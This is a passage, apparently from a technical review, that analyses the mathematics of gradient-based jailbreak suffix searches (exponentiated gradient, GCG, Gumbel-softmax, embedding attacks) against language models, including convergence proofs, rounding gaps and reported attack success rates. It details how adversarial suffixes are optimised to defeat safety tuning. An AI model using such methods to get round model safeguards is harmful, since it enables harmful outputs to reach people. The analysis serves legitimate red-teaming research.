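$$v_t = \frac{\nabla h(X_{t-1}) - \nabla h(X_t)}{\eta} + \nabla F(X_t) - \nabla F(X_{t-1}).$$

If the slope that remains at $X_t$ after accounting for the constraints is zero, $X_t$ is stationary. The proof assumes that $\nabla h$ is Lipschitz on the whole space, with constant $L_h$. The remaining slope is then at most $(L_h/\eta + L)$ times the length of the last move, so it approaches zero as the length of the moves does.

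Negative entropy has no such constant. It isn't defined for negative numbers, and its derivative, $\log x + 1$, falls to minus infinity as $x$ approaches zero. If one step raises a token's weight from $10^{-6}$ to $1.105 \times 10^{-6}$, the weight changes by about $10^{-7}$, but the derivative of the kernel changes by 0.1, nearly a million times as much. Dividing by a step size of 0.1 gives a slope of about 1, even though the row has hardly moved. A short move is therefore no evidence that the search is near a stationary point.

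The proof works for a search that keeps every weight at or above some fixed $\delta > 0$, because $1/\delta$ can then serve as the constant. *Stochastic Mirror Descent under Iterate-Dependent Markov Noise* handles non-convex losses on the simplex this way, by keeping its analysis away from the boundary. But an attacker wants the search to end in usable text, which corresponds to a vertex on the boundary. The required constant grows as the search approaches that vertex, and no constant is large enough at the vertex itself.

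Theorem 1 also leaves out the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property. This is easy to fix for the models in the experiments, because their target losses are analytic in exact arithmetic and therefore have the property.

Finally, the conclusion of Theorem 1 is wrong as worded, because a stationary point on the simplex can have a non-zero gradient. With the loss $-p_1$ on a row of two tokens, the gradient is $(-1, 0)$ everywhere, so it is Lipschitz. From any start with positive weights and with a constant step size, exponentiated gradient descent converges to $(1, 0)$, which minimizes the loss, but the gradient there is still $(-1, 0)$. Boţ and colleagues prove convergence to a critical point of the loss plus the indicator function, which is a stationary point of the constrained problem. Theorem 1 could be true only if its conclusion is read the same way.

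### Spurious stationary points

The kernel condition matters, and Chen and colleagues show what can happen without it. They define a spurious stationary point as a point that is not stationary but would be if every weight that is now zero had to stay zero.

For example, a row might have weights 0.6, 0.4 and 0, with loss derivatives 2, 2 and −1. Moving weight to the third token would lower the loss, but exponentiated gradient descent multiplies the first two weights by the same factor and leaves the third at zero, so rescaling returns the row to its original values.

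At a vertex, one token has all the weight. If the zeros have to stay at zero, that weight has to stay at 1, so no move is possible. Every vertex that isn't truly stationary is therefore a spurious stationary point. Chen and colleagues prove this for kernels such as negative entropy and for any set defined by linear equations and non-negative variables, including the set of relaxed prompts. They also show that a kernel whose gradient is Lipschitz everywhere has no spurious stationary points. The proof of Theorem 1 lacks this condition, which would have ruled them out.

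In exact arithmetic, a search that starts with positive weights never reaches such a point, but it can stall nearby, as in the previous section's two-token example. The length of the stall depends on the starting weight. Suppose the better of two tokens starts with a weight of $10^{-6}$, its derivative is lower by 1, and the step size is 0.1. The better token then needs about $\log(10^6)/0.1 \approx 138$ steps to reach a weight of one half. Starting from $10^{-12}$, it needs about 276. Each further tenfold reduction in the starting weight adds about 23 steps. If the derivatives differed by 0.01 instead of 1, all of these step counts would be 100 times as large.

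The loss hardly changes for most of this time. The better token's weight starts at $10^{-6}$, is still only about 2% after 100 steps, and reaches 98% by about step 177. Someone who stopped the run after 80 steps because the loss had levelled off would wrongly conclude that it had converged.

A search's own earlier updates can also cause such a delay. The logarithm of the ratio between two weights equals its starting value plus the step size times the sum of all past differences in their derivatives. If the gradient favours token A over token B by 1 for 138 steps, B's weight falls to about a millionth of A's. Changes elsewhere in the suffix may then make B the better choice, since the best token at one position depends on the tokens at the others. Even if the gradient now favours B just as strongly, B's weight needs another 138 steps to match A's.

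For a convex loss, Chen and colleagues recall a known result that the loss after $K$ steps exceeds its minimum by at most $D/(\eta K)$, where $D$ is the Bregman distance from the starting point to the minimum. If the minimum puts all the weight on a token that started with weight $10^{-6}$, $D$ is about 13.8, and the excess is at most about $138/K$ at $\eta = 0.1$. If all 32,000 tokens start with equal weights, $D$ is about 10.4 whichever token gets all the weight at the minimum. The target loss isn't convex, so this bound doesn't apply to prompt search.

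Smaller steps don't remove the problem either. *On exploration of an interior mirror descent flow* (2025) studies the continuous path that such methods follow as their steps become infinitely small. Spurious stationary points are points where this path can stop even though they are not stationary for the original problem. The difficulty comes from how the method measures distance near the boundary.

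### Repairing the theorem

Biswas and colleagues do not seem to have published a correction, but most of what they wanted to prove is true for the plain update. One part has a short proof. Suppose the search starts with positive weights, keeps its step size constant and converges to a single prompt. In one row of that prompt, let $a$ be a token with positive weight, and suppose another token $b$ has a smaller derivative. Near the limit, every step multiplies $p_b/p_a$ by a factor that stays above some number greater than 1, so the ratio grows without bound. This is impossible because $p_a$ approaches a positive number. So no token has a smaller derivative than one with positive weight, which is the condition for a stationary row.

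This argument also shows that a spurious stationary point can delay the search but cannot be its limit. It doesn't show that the search approaches a single prompt. Chen and So's 2026 theorem proves this for analytic losses, provided that the step size suits the loss. Together, the two arguments support a corrected version of Theorem 1, in which the search converges to a point that is stationary on the simplex if the loss is analytic, the starting point is positive and the step size is suitable.

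An older result excludes saddle points as well. Panageas, Piliouras and Wang (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update as a Distributed Constrained Optimization Algorithm*, studied a variant of the multiplicative update on a product of simplices, which is the shape of the set of relaxed suffixes. They proved that, with small enough steps, it converges to a point that also meets the second-order conditions for a minimum from every starting point outside a set of zero volume, so a random start is enough. The function only has to be twice continuously differentiable. Using the result here would require showing that it also holds for the exponential form of the update.

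None of this guarantees that the search reaches a global minimum. *Langevin Multiplicative Weights Update with Applications in Polynomial Portfolio Management* (2025) adds random noise to the update, scaled to fit the geometry of the simplex, and proves that this version converges in expectation to a slightly biased global optimum. This is much closer to what an attacker would want, but the lower bounds in the previous section make it unlikely that any method could do this quickly on every loss. Biswas and colleagues also didn't add noise to their update.

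### The search that the experiments ran

The experiments used the Adam version of the method, which Theorem 1 does not cover. The exponent in this version contains a running average of recent derivatives, divided by the square root of a running average of their squares, in place of the current derivative $g_j$. Biswas and colleagues also added two sparsity terms to the loss and strengthened them during the run, so the function being minimised kept changing.

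A small example shows why Adam makes a difference. Suppose a row has two tokens and the loss is $p_1 + 2p_2$, which is lowest when the first token has all the weight. The derivatives are always 1 and 2. Starting from equal weights with a step size of 0.1, the plain update gives the first token 99% of the weight in 46 steps. Adam divides each derivative by its own typical size, so both become almost exactly 1. Both weights then shrink by nearly the same factor, and the rescaling undoes the change.

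Only the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero still separates the tokens. With the value of $10^{-4}$ that Biswas and colleagues used, the first token takes more than 900,000 steps to reach 99%. If the constant were zero, the row would never move, and the search would "converge" at once to a point that is not stationary.

Subtracting 1 from both derivatives lowers the loss by exactly 1 everywhere on the simplex, so the problem is unchanged and the plain update behaves as before. With Adam, however, the new derivatives, 0 and 1, remain different, and the first token reaches 99% in 46 steps. The Adam version therefore depends on a feature of the gradient that doesn't affect which prompt is best. No proof for the plain update can be extended to Adam without accounting for this dependence.

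The stall may be rare in practice. Each row has 32,000 tokens, so some derivatives are likely to be positive and others negative, and they change as the prompt changes. When the signs are mixed, Adam can shorten the delays near a vertex. If two tokens have derivatives of −0.01 and 0.01 and the better one starts at $10^{-6}$, the plain update needs about 6,900 steps to bring it to one half, and the Adam version needs about 70. So Adam may well have helped the experiments, even though using it means the theorem does not cover them.

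### What the experiments found

Biswas and colleagues tested five open models from 2023 and 2024 on 200 requests, the first 50 each from AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. Exponentiated and projected gradient descent started from 20 random rows, and GCG started from 20 exclamation marks. When answering, the models always chose the most probable token. All the methods ran for the same number of epochs, or rounds of updates.

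The table gives success rates in percent. The column for shared suffixes shows results for one suffix used on all 50 requests in a collection, while the other columns are for suffixes optimised separately for each request.

| Model | Exponentiated gradient | Exponentiated gradient, shared suffix | GCG | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| Vicuna | 31.5 | 37.5 | 25.5 | 29.5 |
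| MPT | 45.5 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 24.5 |
| Falcon | 50.5 | 25.5 | 47.5 | 25.0 |
| Mistral | 60.0 | 52.0 | 49.5 | 46.0 |

With separate suffixes, exponentiated gradient descent did best on every model. Its lead over GCG, which Zou and colleagues published without a convergence theorem, ranged from 10.5 percentage points on Mistral to 2.5 on MPT. The lead on MPT is five requests out of 200, too few to show a reliable difference. Theorem 1 doesn't cover the Adam version, so it can't account for the lead on any of the models.

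On JailbreakBench, a single shared suffix succeeded against Vicuna on 30 of the 50 requests, while suffixes optimised for each request succeeded on only 15. Each separate search could in principle have found the shared suffix too, so either the searches missed suffixes with a lower loss, or a lower loss didn't always make an attack more likely to work. A guarantee of convergence to a stationary point is compatible with both explanations.

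Biswas and colleagues also tested suffixes on models other than the ones they were optimised for. Suffixes made for Llama 2 succeeded on 47% of requests to Mistral, against 60% for suffixes made for Mistral itself. Convergence on Llama 2's loss doesn't imply convergence on Mistral's, so most of the success on Mistral didn't require a search that had converged on Mistral's loss. The tables don't include results for requests sent without a suffix, and Mistral might have answered some of these anyway. Suffixes also worked on about one request in five to GPT-3.5. Biswas and colleagues report only limited success with a newer model, GPT-4o mini, and with several versions of Anthropic's Claude.

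The evidence for convergence is the plot in which the median loss falls close to zero within 200 epochs. Neither paper specifies whether this is the relaxed loss or the discrete loss, although the algorithm computes both. Plots of this kind usually show the quantity being minimised, which here would be the relaxed loss. But the remark that the loss levels off after a few hundred iterations comes just after a description of the discrete loss.

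Whether the plot shows the discrete or the relaxed loss affects how to read the failures on Llama 2. The conference paper describes the curves as very consistent across models and collections. If that includes Llama 2, a median near zero means that at least 25 of the 50 requests in each collection, or at least 100 of the 200 overall, reached a loss near zero. Only 41 attacks succeeded, so at least 59 failed even though the plotted loss was close to zero. If the plot shows the discrete loss, rounding cannot explain those 59 failures, and the cause must be in the model's answers or in how they were judged. If it shows the relaxed loss, some of the failed attacks may have had a good relaxed prompt that stopped working once actual tokens replaced the blends.

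## Rounding a relaxed solution to actual tokens

A relaxed search ends with a blend of tokens at each position, so an attacker who wants usable text has to round each blend to an actual token. The rounding gap is the resulting change in the target loss.

Most relaxed attacks keep the most probable token in each row. This token is also the nearest vertex, as Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*. The squared distance from a row $x$ to the vertex for token $k$ is $\|x\|^2 - 2x_k + 1$, which is smallest when $x_k$ is largest.

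Other attacks adjust the embedding directly, without keeping probabilities, and then choose the token with the nearest embedding. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defines rounding this way, using Euclidean distance. The two rules can pick different tokens from the same blend because one compares distributions and the other compares embeddings.

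### A one-token example

Suppose the suffix has one position and the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, whose embeddings are the numbers −1, +1 and 0.6. Let the loss be the square of the blended embedding. An even blend of A and B has embedding 0 and loss 0, but A and B each have a loss of 1, so rounding to the most probable token gives a gap of 1. Token C, which has no weight in the blend, has a loss of 0.36.

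Many other blends also have a loss of 0, and they don't all round to the same token:

| Weights on A, B, C | Relaxed loss | Most probable token | Loss after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | A or B | 1 |
| 0.44, 0.27, 0.29 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 0.375, 0, 0.625 | 0 | C | 0.36 |

Exponentiated gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 reaches the blend in the middle row if it starts from equal weights. The loss here is convex and the search finds its global minimum, which no theorem guarantees for a real model. Rounding still returns A, even though no token in the vocabulary has a higher loss.

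Rounding to the nearest embedding would return C, the best token, because C's embedding, 0.6, is closer to 0 than −1 or +1 is. This works only because the loss in this example is the squared distance from 0, and a language model's loss has no such simple relation to distance.

Even the best rounding rule leaves a gap of 0.36 in this example, since no token has a lower loss than C. The other 0.64 comes from picking A instead of C. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) separates these two sources of error, and a third, in networks of logic gates trained in relaxed form. Training may stop short of the best relaxed solution, that solution may be better than any discrete one, and the conversion may pick a poor discrete solution. A better rounding rule can reduce only the error from the conversion.

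The gap can also be negative if the search stops before it reaches the global minimum of the relaxed loss, because a nearby vertex may have a lower loss. This can't happen at the global minimum.

### Bounding the gap

If no partial derivative of the loss exceeds $M$ in size, the loss can't change by more than $M$ times the distance moved:

$$|F(\text{rounded}) - F(\text{relaxed})| \le M\,\|\text{rounded} - \text{relaxed}\|_1.$$

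The $\ell_1$ norm on the right is the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights. Rounding a row whose largest weight is $p$ raises that weight by $1-p$ and lowers the others by a total of $1-p$, so the row contributes $2(1-p)$ to the norm. With 20 rows at $p = 0.9$, the norm is 4. *PEML* (2026), which relaxes a choice between network designs, states a bound of this kind.

Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.5 for those 20 rows would require $M$ to be 0.125 or less. Nobody has shown that $M$ is that small for a language model's loss. Smooth models do have a finite $M$, because relaxed prompts form a bounded set. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) restates the known result that self-attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different positions, has a Lipschitz constant on any bounded set, though not over all inputs.

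Even when a network is known to have a Lipschitz constant, its size may be hard to find. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Upper bounds are easier to compute, but they multiply the worst cases of successive layers together. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025) trained language models with such bounds built in. Their 145-million-parameter model reached 21% accuracy on internet text when they kept the bound below 10. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$.

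Their bound concerns a different function and measures distance differently, but its scale illustrates the problem. If $M$ were $10^{264}$, guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 over 20 rows would require each row to be within about $10^{-266}$ of a single token. The true sensitivity of a model is surely far smaller, so a bound like this can't show whether a rounding step is harmless or ruinous.

Convergence to a stationary point does help a little. Moving weight among the tokens already in the blend then leaves the loss unchanged to first order, and only the curvature matters. If the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, the gap at an exactly stationary point is at most

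$$\frac{L}{2}\,\|\text{rounded} - \text{relaxed}\|_2^2 \;\le\; L \sum_{\text{rows}} (1-p)^2.$$

For 20 rows, this is $0.2L$ at $p = 0.9$ and $0.002L$ at $p = 0.99$. In the one-token example, the tighter expression on the left gives an upper bound of 1.18 on the gap for the even blend of A and B, and the actual gap is 1.

Biswas and colleagues' step size satisfies the descent condition only if $L$ is below 10. In that case, the gap would be at most 2 at $p = 0.9$ and at most 0.02 at $p = 0.99$. But $L$ is unknown, and the argument applies only to a prompt that is stationary for the target loss alone, without the penalties they added.

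### Searches that move the embedding

A search over embeddings can leave the region of blends of token embeddings, because nothing keeps it near the vocabulary. Early work on ordinary classification tasks showed that the nearest token reveals little about such a point.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that embeddings can perform a task while rounding to text unrelated to it. They optimised embeddings to make GPT-2, an older language model, perform five tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, and added a penalty that pulled the embeddings towards a chosen text. They used 62 texts unrelated to the tasks: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences, one of them a line of computer code. On four of the five tasks, the embeddings rounded to at least 94% of the chosen words on average, while accuracy fell by no more than about 2% compared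 with embeddings optimised without the penalty.

This happens because each token is the nearest one to infinitely many points in a region of embedding space. The model processes the exact point, and its many layers can turn small differences between points into different behaviour. In the sentiment task, the loss of accuracy shrank from 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% on the largest, which suggests that larger models can more easily behave differently at points with the same nearest token.

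A similar failure appeared in attacks on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, tried to keep a model reasoning endlessly rather than get harmful text from it. They optimised a single embedding placed before the question. With this embedding, a reasoning version of Llama with eight billion parameters reached the 4,000-token limit on all of the first 50 problems in a mathematics benchmark, compared with 2% without it. When they replaced the embedding with the nearest token, the loss typically returned to its level before optimisation.

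Zhang and colleagues then tried to make the embedding more robust by adding random noise during the optimisation, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2, ten times the spread of the model's embedding values. The search still converged, but the loss after rounding stayed high. Rounding every few hundred steps and continuing from there didn't help either. The loss jumped at each rounding, fell again, and jumped just as far the next time. They also tested other measures of distance, without success.

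An embedding that tolerates random noise may still fail when rounded to the nearest token, because random noise is spread across all directions while rounding moves the embedding in one particular direction. It's also possible that no single token can trap the model in this way, in which case no rounding rule would work. Trying every token would settle the question, since there is only one position and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues instead wrote the embedding into the model's embedding table as the entry for a chosen trigger, which changes the model and so is no longer a search for a prompt.

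Rounded embeddings have also done poorly against safety-tuned models. Biswas and colleagues tested four attacks, including SoftPromptThreats, which optimises embeddings and in its original form produces no text. They rounded its results to the nearest tokens, and it had the lowest success rate of the four on all five models, from 6% on Llama 2 to 30% on Mistral.

### Making the rows sharper

Both bounds shrink as the largest weight in each row approaches 1, so designers of relaxed attacks try to concentrate each row's weight on one token before rounding. Hu and colleagues found that the loss rose sharply when they rounded without this step, because the optimised rows spread their weight over many tokens.

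**Gumbel-softmax.** The relaxed loss is computed on an average embedding, so it can differ from the average loss of the tokens in the blend. In the one-token example, the even blend of A and B has a loss of 0, but a token drawn at random from it always has a loss of 1. If a search instead minimised the average loss of randomly drawn suffixes, its result could be rounded without raising that average, by fixing one position at a time to the token with the lowest average loss. But a gradient can't pass through a random choice between tokens.

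Gumbel-softmax sampling gives each token an adjustable score, adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a number called the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. The probabilities are close to even at a high temperature, but at a low temperature almost all the weight goes to one token, more often one with a high score. The probabilities remain a smooth function of the scores, so gradients are available.

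GBDA, the relaxed attack that had no successes against Llama 2 in 2023, works this way. Geisler and colleagues point out that sampling may not be enough, because each draw can be almost a single token while the distribution behind the draws stays spread out. If two tokens have equal scores, each comes up in half the draws, and picking the highest-scoring token is arbitrary. In their tests on Vicuna, GBDA succeeded on 40% of requests after a minute per prompt, less than half the rate of projected gradient descent.

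**Entropy projection.** Projected gradient descent already tends to produce exact zeros, because projecting onto the simplex sets negative weights to zero. Geisler and colleagues added a correction that limits how much a row can blend tokens, as measured by the Gini index, $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$. The index is 0 for a single token and close to 1 for an even blend of many. If it exceeds the limit, the method pushes the row directly away from the even blend of its tokens. With a limit of 0.32, a row of 0.6 and 0.4 becomes 0.8 and 0.2.

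The push can create negative weights, and after the method removes them, the row may still exceed the limit. With the same limit, a row of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 ends at about 0.54, 0.46 and 0, and its index of about 0.50 is still too high. Further corrections in the following steps bring it down.

The measured benefit was small. On Vicuna, a 2023 model, the mean cross-entropy was 0.092 with neither of two refinements, 0.085 when the suffix could change length, and 0.078 when the entropy projection was added as well. The standard errors, between 0.009 and 0.014, are at least as large as the differences. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of their method's advantage over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. The ablation also gives only one loss for each variant, so it doesn't measure how much rounding changes the loss.

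For one request to Falcon, they counted the tokens that still had positive weight at each position, and the number fell from about 65,000 to about 10. Ten choices at each of 20 positions still allow $10^{20}$ suffixes. The search sometimes needed many more steps to find a better suffix, which led them to remark that discrete prompts are much harder to find than relaxed ones.

Hu and colleagues enforce sparsity by limiting how many tokens can have positive weight at each position, and they tighten the limit as the loss falls. The limit is the average of 1/p over the target tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each one. If every target token has a probability of 0.25, each position may blend up to four tokens. If every probability is 0.8, the average is 1.25, so in a 20-token prompt, five positions may blend two tokens and the other 15 must hold one.

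On Llama 2, their method succeeded on 77.7% of requests, against 53.8% for GCG with a similar amount of computation. On the stricter task of making the model produce an exact string, it succeeded 15.5% of the time, against 41.3% for GCG. When they passed its best unsuccessful suffixes to a short run of GCG, the rate on this task rose to 72.4%. They attribute the weakness to slow convergence at low losses, but the improvement from GCG suggests that a relaxed search may get close to a solution and still need a search over actual tokens to reach it.

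Biswas and colleagues add two penalties to the loss, both with the same small coefficient. The first is the negative entropy of each row, so minimising the loss favours higher entropy, which makes the rows smoother. The second is the negative logarithm of the largest weight in each row, which counteracts the first by making the rows sharper.

For a row of two tokens, the sum of the two penalties is lowest when the larger weight is about 0.78. For a row of 32,000 tokens, it is lowest when one token has about 12% of the weight and the others share the rest evenly. Starting from nearly even weights, the penalties therefore sharpen the row at first, but they don't push all the weight onto one token. Biswas and colleagues describe the entropy term as smoothing in one place and credit both terms with promoting sparsity in another. Their plot for Llama 2 shows much larger top weights with both penalties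 than with neither, but the entropy term's contribution can't be isolated from that comparison.

### Measurements from 2026

The cleanest recent measurements of a rounding gap come from outside prompt search. *Differentiable Virtual-Slot Partitioning for Adaptive Tokenization in Vision Transformers* (2026) relaxes the choice of how a model divides an image into pieces. Rounding lowered the cross-entropy by 0.008 on average, a slight improvement. It helped 52% of images and hurt 48%, and the predicted label changed for only about 5%. Most of the relaxed values were already close to 0 or 1, so rounding hardly moved them. In *PEML*, rounding the choice of network design lowered performance by 0.7 percentage points.

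Results are less uniform in work closer to adversarial prompts. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) optimises tokens to inflate the scores that reward models give to a language model's reasoning. It uses relaxed rows with an entropy penalty and reports scores for actual tokens. With 100 tokens, one reward model's score rose from 0.237 to 0.954, while a Qwen model's fell from 0.658 to 0.437. A large rounding gap could have caused the fall, but so could a poor search.

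*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) returns to Gumbel-softmax and lowers the temperature during the run, so that by the end each row puts nearly all its weight on one token. It reports higher success rates than GCG at about 33 times the speed, and takes this as evidence that gradual sharpening can overcome the gap. The evidence is indirect, because a better relaxed search would also raise the success rate. Larger models resisted the attacks within the available budgets.

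The size of the problem may depend on the aim of the search. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) searched for suffixes that reproduce the effect of editing a model's internal state, using freely optimised embeddings as an upper limit on what a suffix could achieve. Actual tokens reproduced the effect almost perfectly when the aim was to make the model answer in German, but less well when it was to stop the model refusing. Akar searched for the tokens directly, so these results concern what tokens can express, not how well a blend of tokens rounds.

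### What sharpening does to a convergence proof

Each of these devices changes the problem a convergence theorem would have to cover. With Gumbel-softmax, the search follows noisy gradients of the loss averaged over the Gumbel noise, and that average changes with the temperature. As the temperature falls, the loss also curves more sharply as a function of the scores, so a convergence proof requires smaller and smaller steps.

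Entropy projection and sparsity limits make the set of allowed prompts non-convex. For example, an even blend of two tokens violates the limit, although each token satisfies it alone. Proofs for projected gradient descent usually assume the set is convex. Hu and colleagues add that their sparsity step isn't a true projection, because it doesn't return the nearest allowed point, and that their limit changes with the loss.

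The penalties in the exponentiated gradient attack conflict with its theorem in another way. The derivative of the entropy term goes to infinity as a weight approaches zero, so the penalised loss has no Lipschitz gradient on the simplex. The sharpening term is also not differentiable where a row's two largest weights are equal.

Sharpening can also make a search stall. Hu and colleagues avoid using a softmax to compute rows from scores because the gradient for each score is proportional to the token's weight. Once that weight is close to zero, the score hardly moves. Weights near zero behave similarly under exponentiated gradient descent. Pushing rows towards vertices early may therefore leave the search stuck with a bad token.

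Maus and colleagues avoid the gap by computing the loss only after rounding. The loss is then constant within each region that rounds to a single suffix, so its gradient there is zero and they have to use gradient-free methods.

A smooth penalty can remove the rounding gap without invalidating the convergence proof. Suppose the search adds the Gini index of each row, multiplied by a fixed number $\lambda$, to the target loss. In the one-token example, each of the three tokens is a local minimum of the total once $\lambda$ exceeds 2, and no blend of tokens is a local minimum once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.36. With $\lambda = 3$, exponentiated gradient descent with small steps from equal weights ends at token A. Rounding does not change this solution, but its target loss is still 1.

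The same happens with a full vocabulary if $\lambda$ is large enough. All $32{,}000^{20}$ suffixes become local minima, and converging to any of them would satisfy a theorem that guarantees convergence to a stationary point.

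## Searching over tokens directly, and what can be proved about it

A search that uses actual tokens at every step needs no rounding, so its loss is always the discrete loss. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) works this way, but it has no convergence theorem. A simpler search that tries every swap has been proved to converge, but it is far too slow to use.

### One step of GCG

At each step, the program computes the gradient of the target loss with respect to the one-hot matrix of the current suffix. The gradient has an entry for every vocabulary token at every position, and the program shortlists the 256 tokens with the lowest entries at each position. It then creates 512 candidates, each by replacing the token at a random position with a random token from that position's shortlist. It runs the model on all the candidates and uses the one with the lowest loss as the next suffix.

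*AutoPrompt* picks one position before each step, and this made a large difference in the 2023 comparison, even with the same number of candidates. Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 produce exact strings and succeeded on 57% of them with GCG and 3% with *AutoPrompt*.

The gradient is less suited to guiding token swaps than relaxed descent, which takes a short step and then recomputes the gradient. A swap from token $a$ to token $b$ moves all the weight in a row at once. The first-order estimate of the change in loss is still $g_b - g_a$, the difference between the two partial derivatives. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$, this estimate can be wrong by as much as $L$, because the error is at most $L/2$ times the squared distance between two vertices, which is 2. For a language model, $L$ may well exceed the loss.

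The gradient estimate can rank tokens wrongly, as the previous section's one-token example shows. Tokens A, B and C have embeddings −1, +1 and 0.6, and the loss is the square of the embedding. The current token is A, with a loss of 1. The partial derivatives are 2, −2 and −1.2, so the estimated change is −4 for a swap to B and −3.2 for a swap to C. The true changes are 0 and −0.64. The gradient ranks B first, although swapping to B would not reduce the loss. A search that computes both losses exactly picks C, the token with the lowest loss.

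### Trying every swap

Two suffixes are neighbours if they differ at exactly one position, and a suffix is single-swap optimal if none of its neighbours has a lower loss. An exhaustive search computes the loss of every neighbour of the current suffix and moves to the best one if that strictly lowers the loss. Otherwise it stops.

This search always stops at a single-swap optimal suffix. Every move lowers the loss, so the search never revisits a suffix, and since there are finitely many suffixes, it must eventually stop. It stops only when no neighbour has a lower loss, which is the definition of single-swap optimal. The proof doesn't require a gradient or a Lipschitz constant, and it holds for any model.

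The number of moves could be finite but still astronomical. The bound is more useful if the search accepts only improvements of at least some fixed size. A search that starts from a loss of 2 and requires an improvement of at least 0.001 each time can make at most 2,000 moves, because the loss can't fall below zero. But each move takes many evaluations. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has $20 \times 31{,}999 = 639{,}980$ neighbours, so checking them all once takes 2.5 times as many evaluations as a 500-step GCG run.

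A single-swap optimal suffix can also be a poor one. Take suffixes of two tokens from a vocabulary of two, with these losses:

| Suffix | Loss |
|---|---|
| aa | 1 |
| ab | 2 |
| ba | 2 |
| bb | 0 |

From aa, both swaps raise the loss to 2, so the search stops there. The best suffix, bb, differs from aa in both positions, so no single swap reaches it. The suffix aa is the discrete counterpart of a local minimum in a continuous problem.

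Trying pairs of swaps would solve this example, but a suffix of 20 tokens has about 195 billion such pairs, and a similar example could still require three swaps. The search can also have very many poor stopping points. Among suffixes that share their first 19 tokens, at most one can be strictly better than all its neighbours, so a loss can have up to $32{,}000^{19}$, or about $4 \times 10^{85}$, suffixes that are strictly better than all their neighbours. Some losses reach that maximum, but nobody knows how close a real model's loss comes to it.

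Being single-swap optimal is also different from being stationary on the simplex. In the one-token example, C is the best token, but it isn't stationary, because blending in a little of A lowers the relaxed loss. A token can also be stationary without being single-swap optimal. Suppose the relaxed loss on a row of two tokens is $1 + p - 2p^2$, where $p$ is the weight on the second. At $p = 0$ the slope is +1, so the first token is a stationary point and even a local minimum, but a full swap to the second token lowers the loss from 1 to 0. A theorem about relaxed descent therefore can't replace a check of the actual swaps, nor can the check replace the theorem.

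No search method is likely to do well on every model. *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding an input with a loss below a given threshold is NP-hard if the model can be any neural network. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a small network. The puzzle is to find truth values that satisfy every clause in a list, with clauses such as "X is true or Y is false or Z is true". A network with one hidden layer can count the unsatisfied clauses, so finding an input that brings the count to zero solves the puzzle. This result applies to the worst case. A particular safety-tuned model might be much easier to search, and attacks on several models have often succeeded.

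### What GCG gives up

GCG tries at most 512 of the 639,980 neighbours at each step, or 0.08%. If none of them improves the loss, many of the others still might, so the suffix is not necessarily single-swap optimal when GCG stops making progress.

Running it for longer doesn't fully solve the problem, because the shortlists depend only on the current suffix. For the 20 positions, they contain 5,120 swaps, or 0.8% of the neighbours. If the gradient leaves a better swap off the shortlist, the search can't try it until the suffix changes. In the row with loss $1 + p - 2p^2$, for example, the gradient predicts that the swap will raise the loss by 1, but the swap lowers it by 1.

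A search without gradients can't get stuck this way. Suppose it draws 512 swaps at random from all the neighbours and moves only if the best one lowers the loss. As long as a better neighbour exists, every step has some chance of drawing it, so with unlimited time the search reaches a single-swap optimal suffix with probability 1. If only one neighbour is better, finding it takes about 1,250 steps on average. GCG would find the same swap in about 10 steps if it were on the shortlist, but otherwise would never find it.

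GCG also lacks the other half of the exhaustive search's guarantee, that the loss never rises. In the pseudocode of Zou and colleagues, each step replaces the current suffix with the best candidate without checking which of the two has the lower loss. If every candidate is worse than the current suffix, the loss rises. The current suffix can be among the candidates by chance, because the pseudocode allows a draw to replace a token with itself. If this is possible at only one of the 20 positions, it happens in about 10% of steps.

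Suppose that, in the two-token table, the candidates include all the neighbours but not the current suffix, so the search has to move at every step. From aa, it moves to ab or ba, and the loss rises from 1 to 2. The next step takes it to bb, which the exhaustive search missed. It then has to return to ab or ba, and the loss keeps alternating between 2 and 0 until the run ends. The search has found the best suffix, but neither its suffixes nor its loss values converge. Whether the attacker benefits depends on which suffix the program returns.

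If the search kept the current suffix whenever no candidate beat it, the loss would never rise. Since the loss can take only finitely many values, it would eventually stop changing. The final suffix might not be single-swap optimal, however, because the shortlist could omit a better swap.

### How good a guide the gradient is

Wang and colleagues directly tested how well the gradient ranks tokens. For each of 20 requests, they chose four suffix positions at random and computed the true loss for every token in the vocabulary at each position. This takes about 2.6 million evaluations for a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary. They then compared the true ranking with the gradient's using rank-biased overlap, which measures the share of tokens that two lists have in common in their first entry, first two entries, first three and so on, and averages those shares. On four models, the gradient's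 ranking scored between 0.503 and 0.517, while random rankings scored about 0.50. Wang and colleagues report that the score typically exceeds 0.90 for image models.

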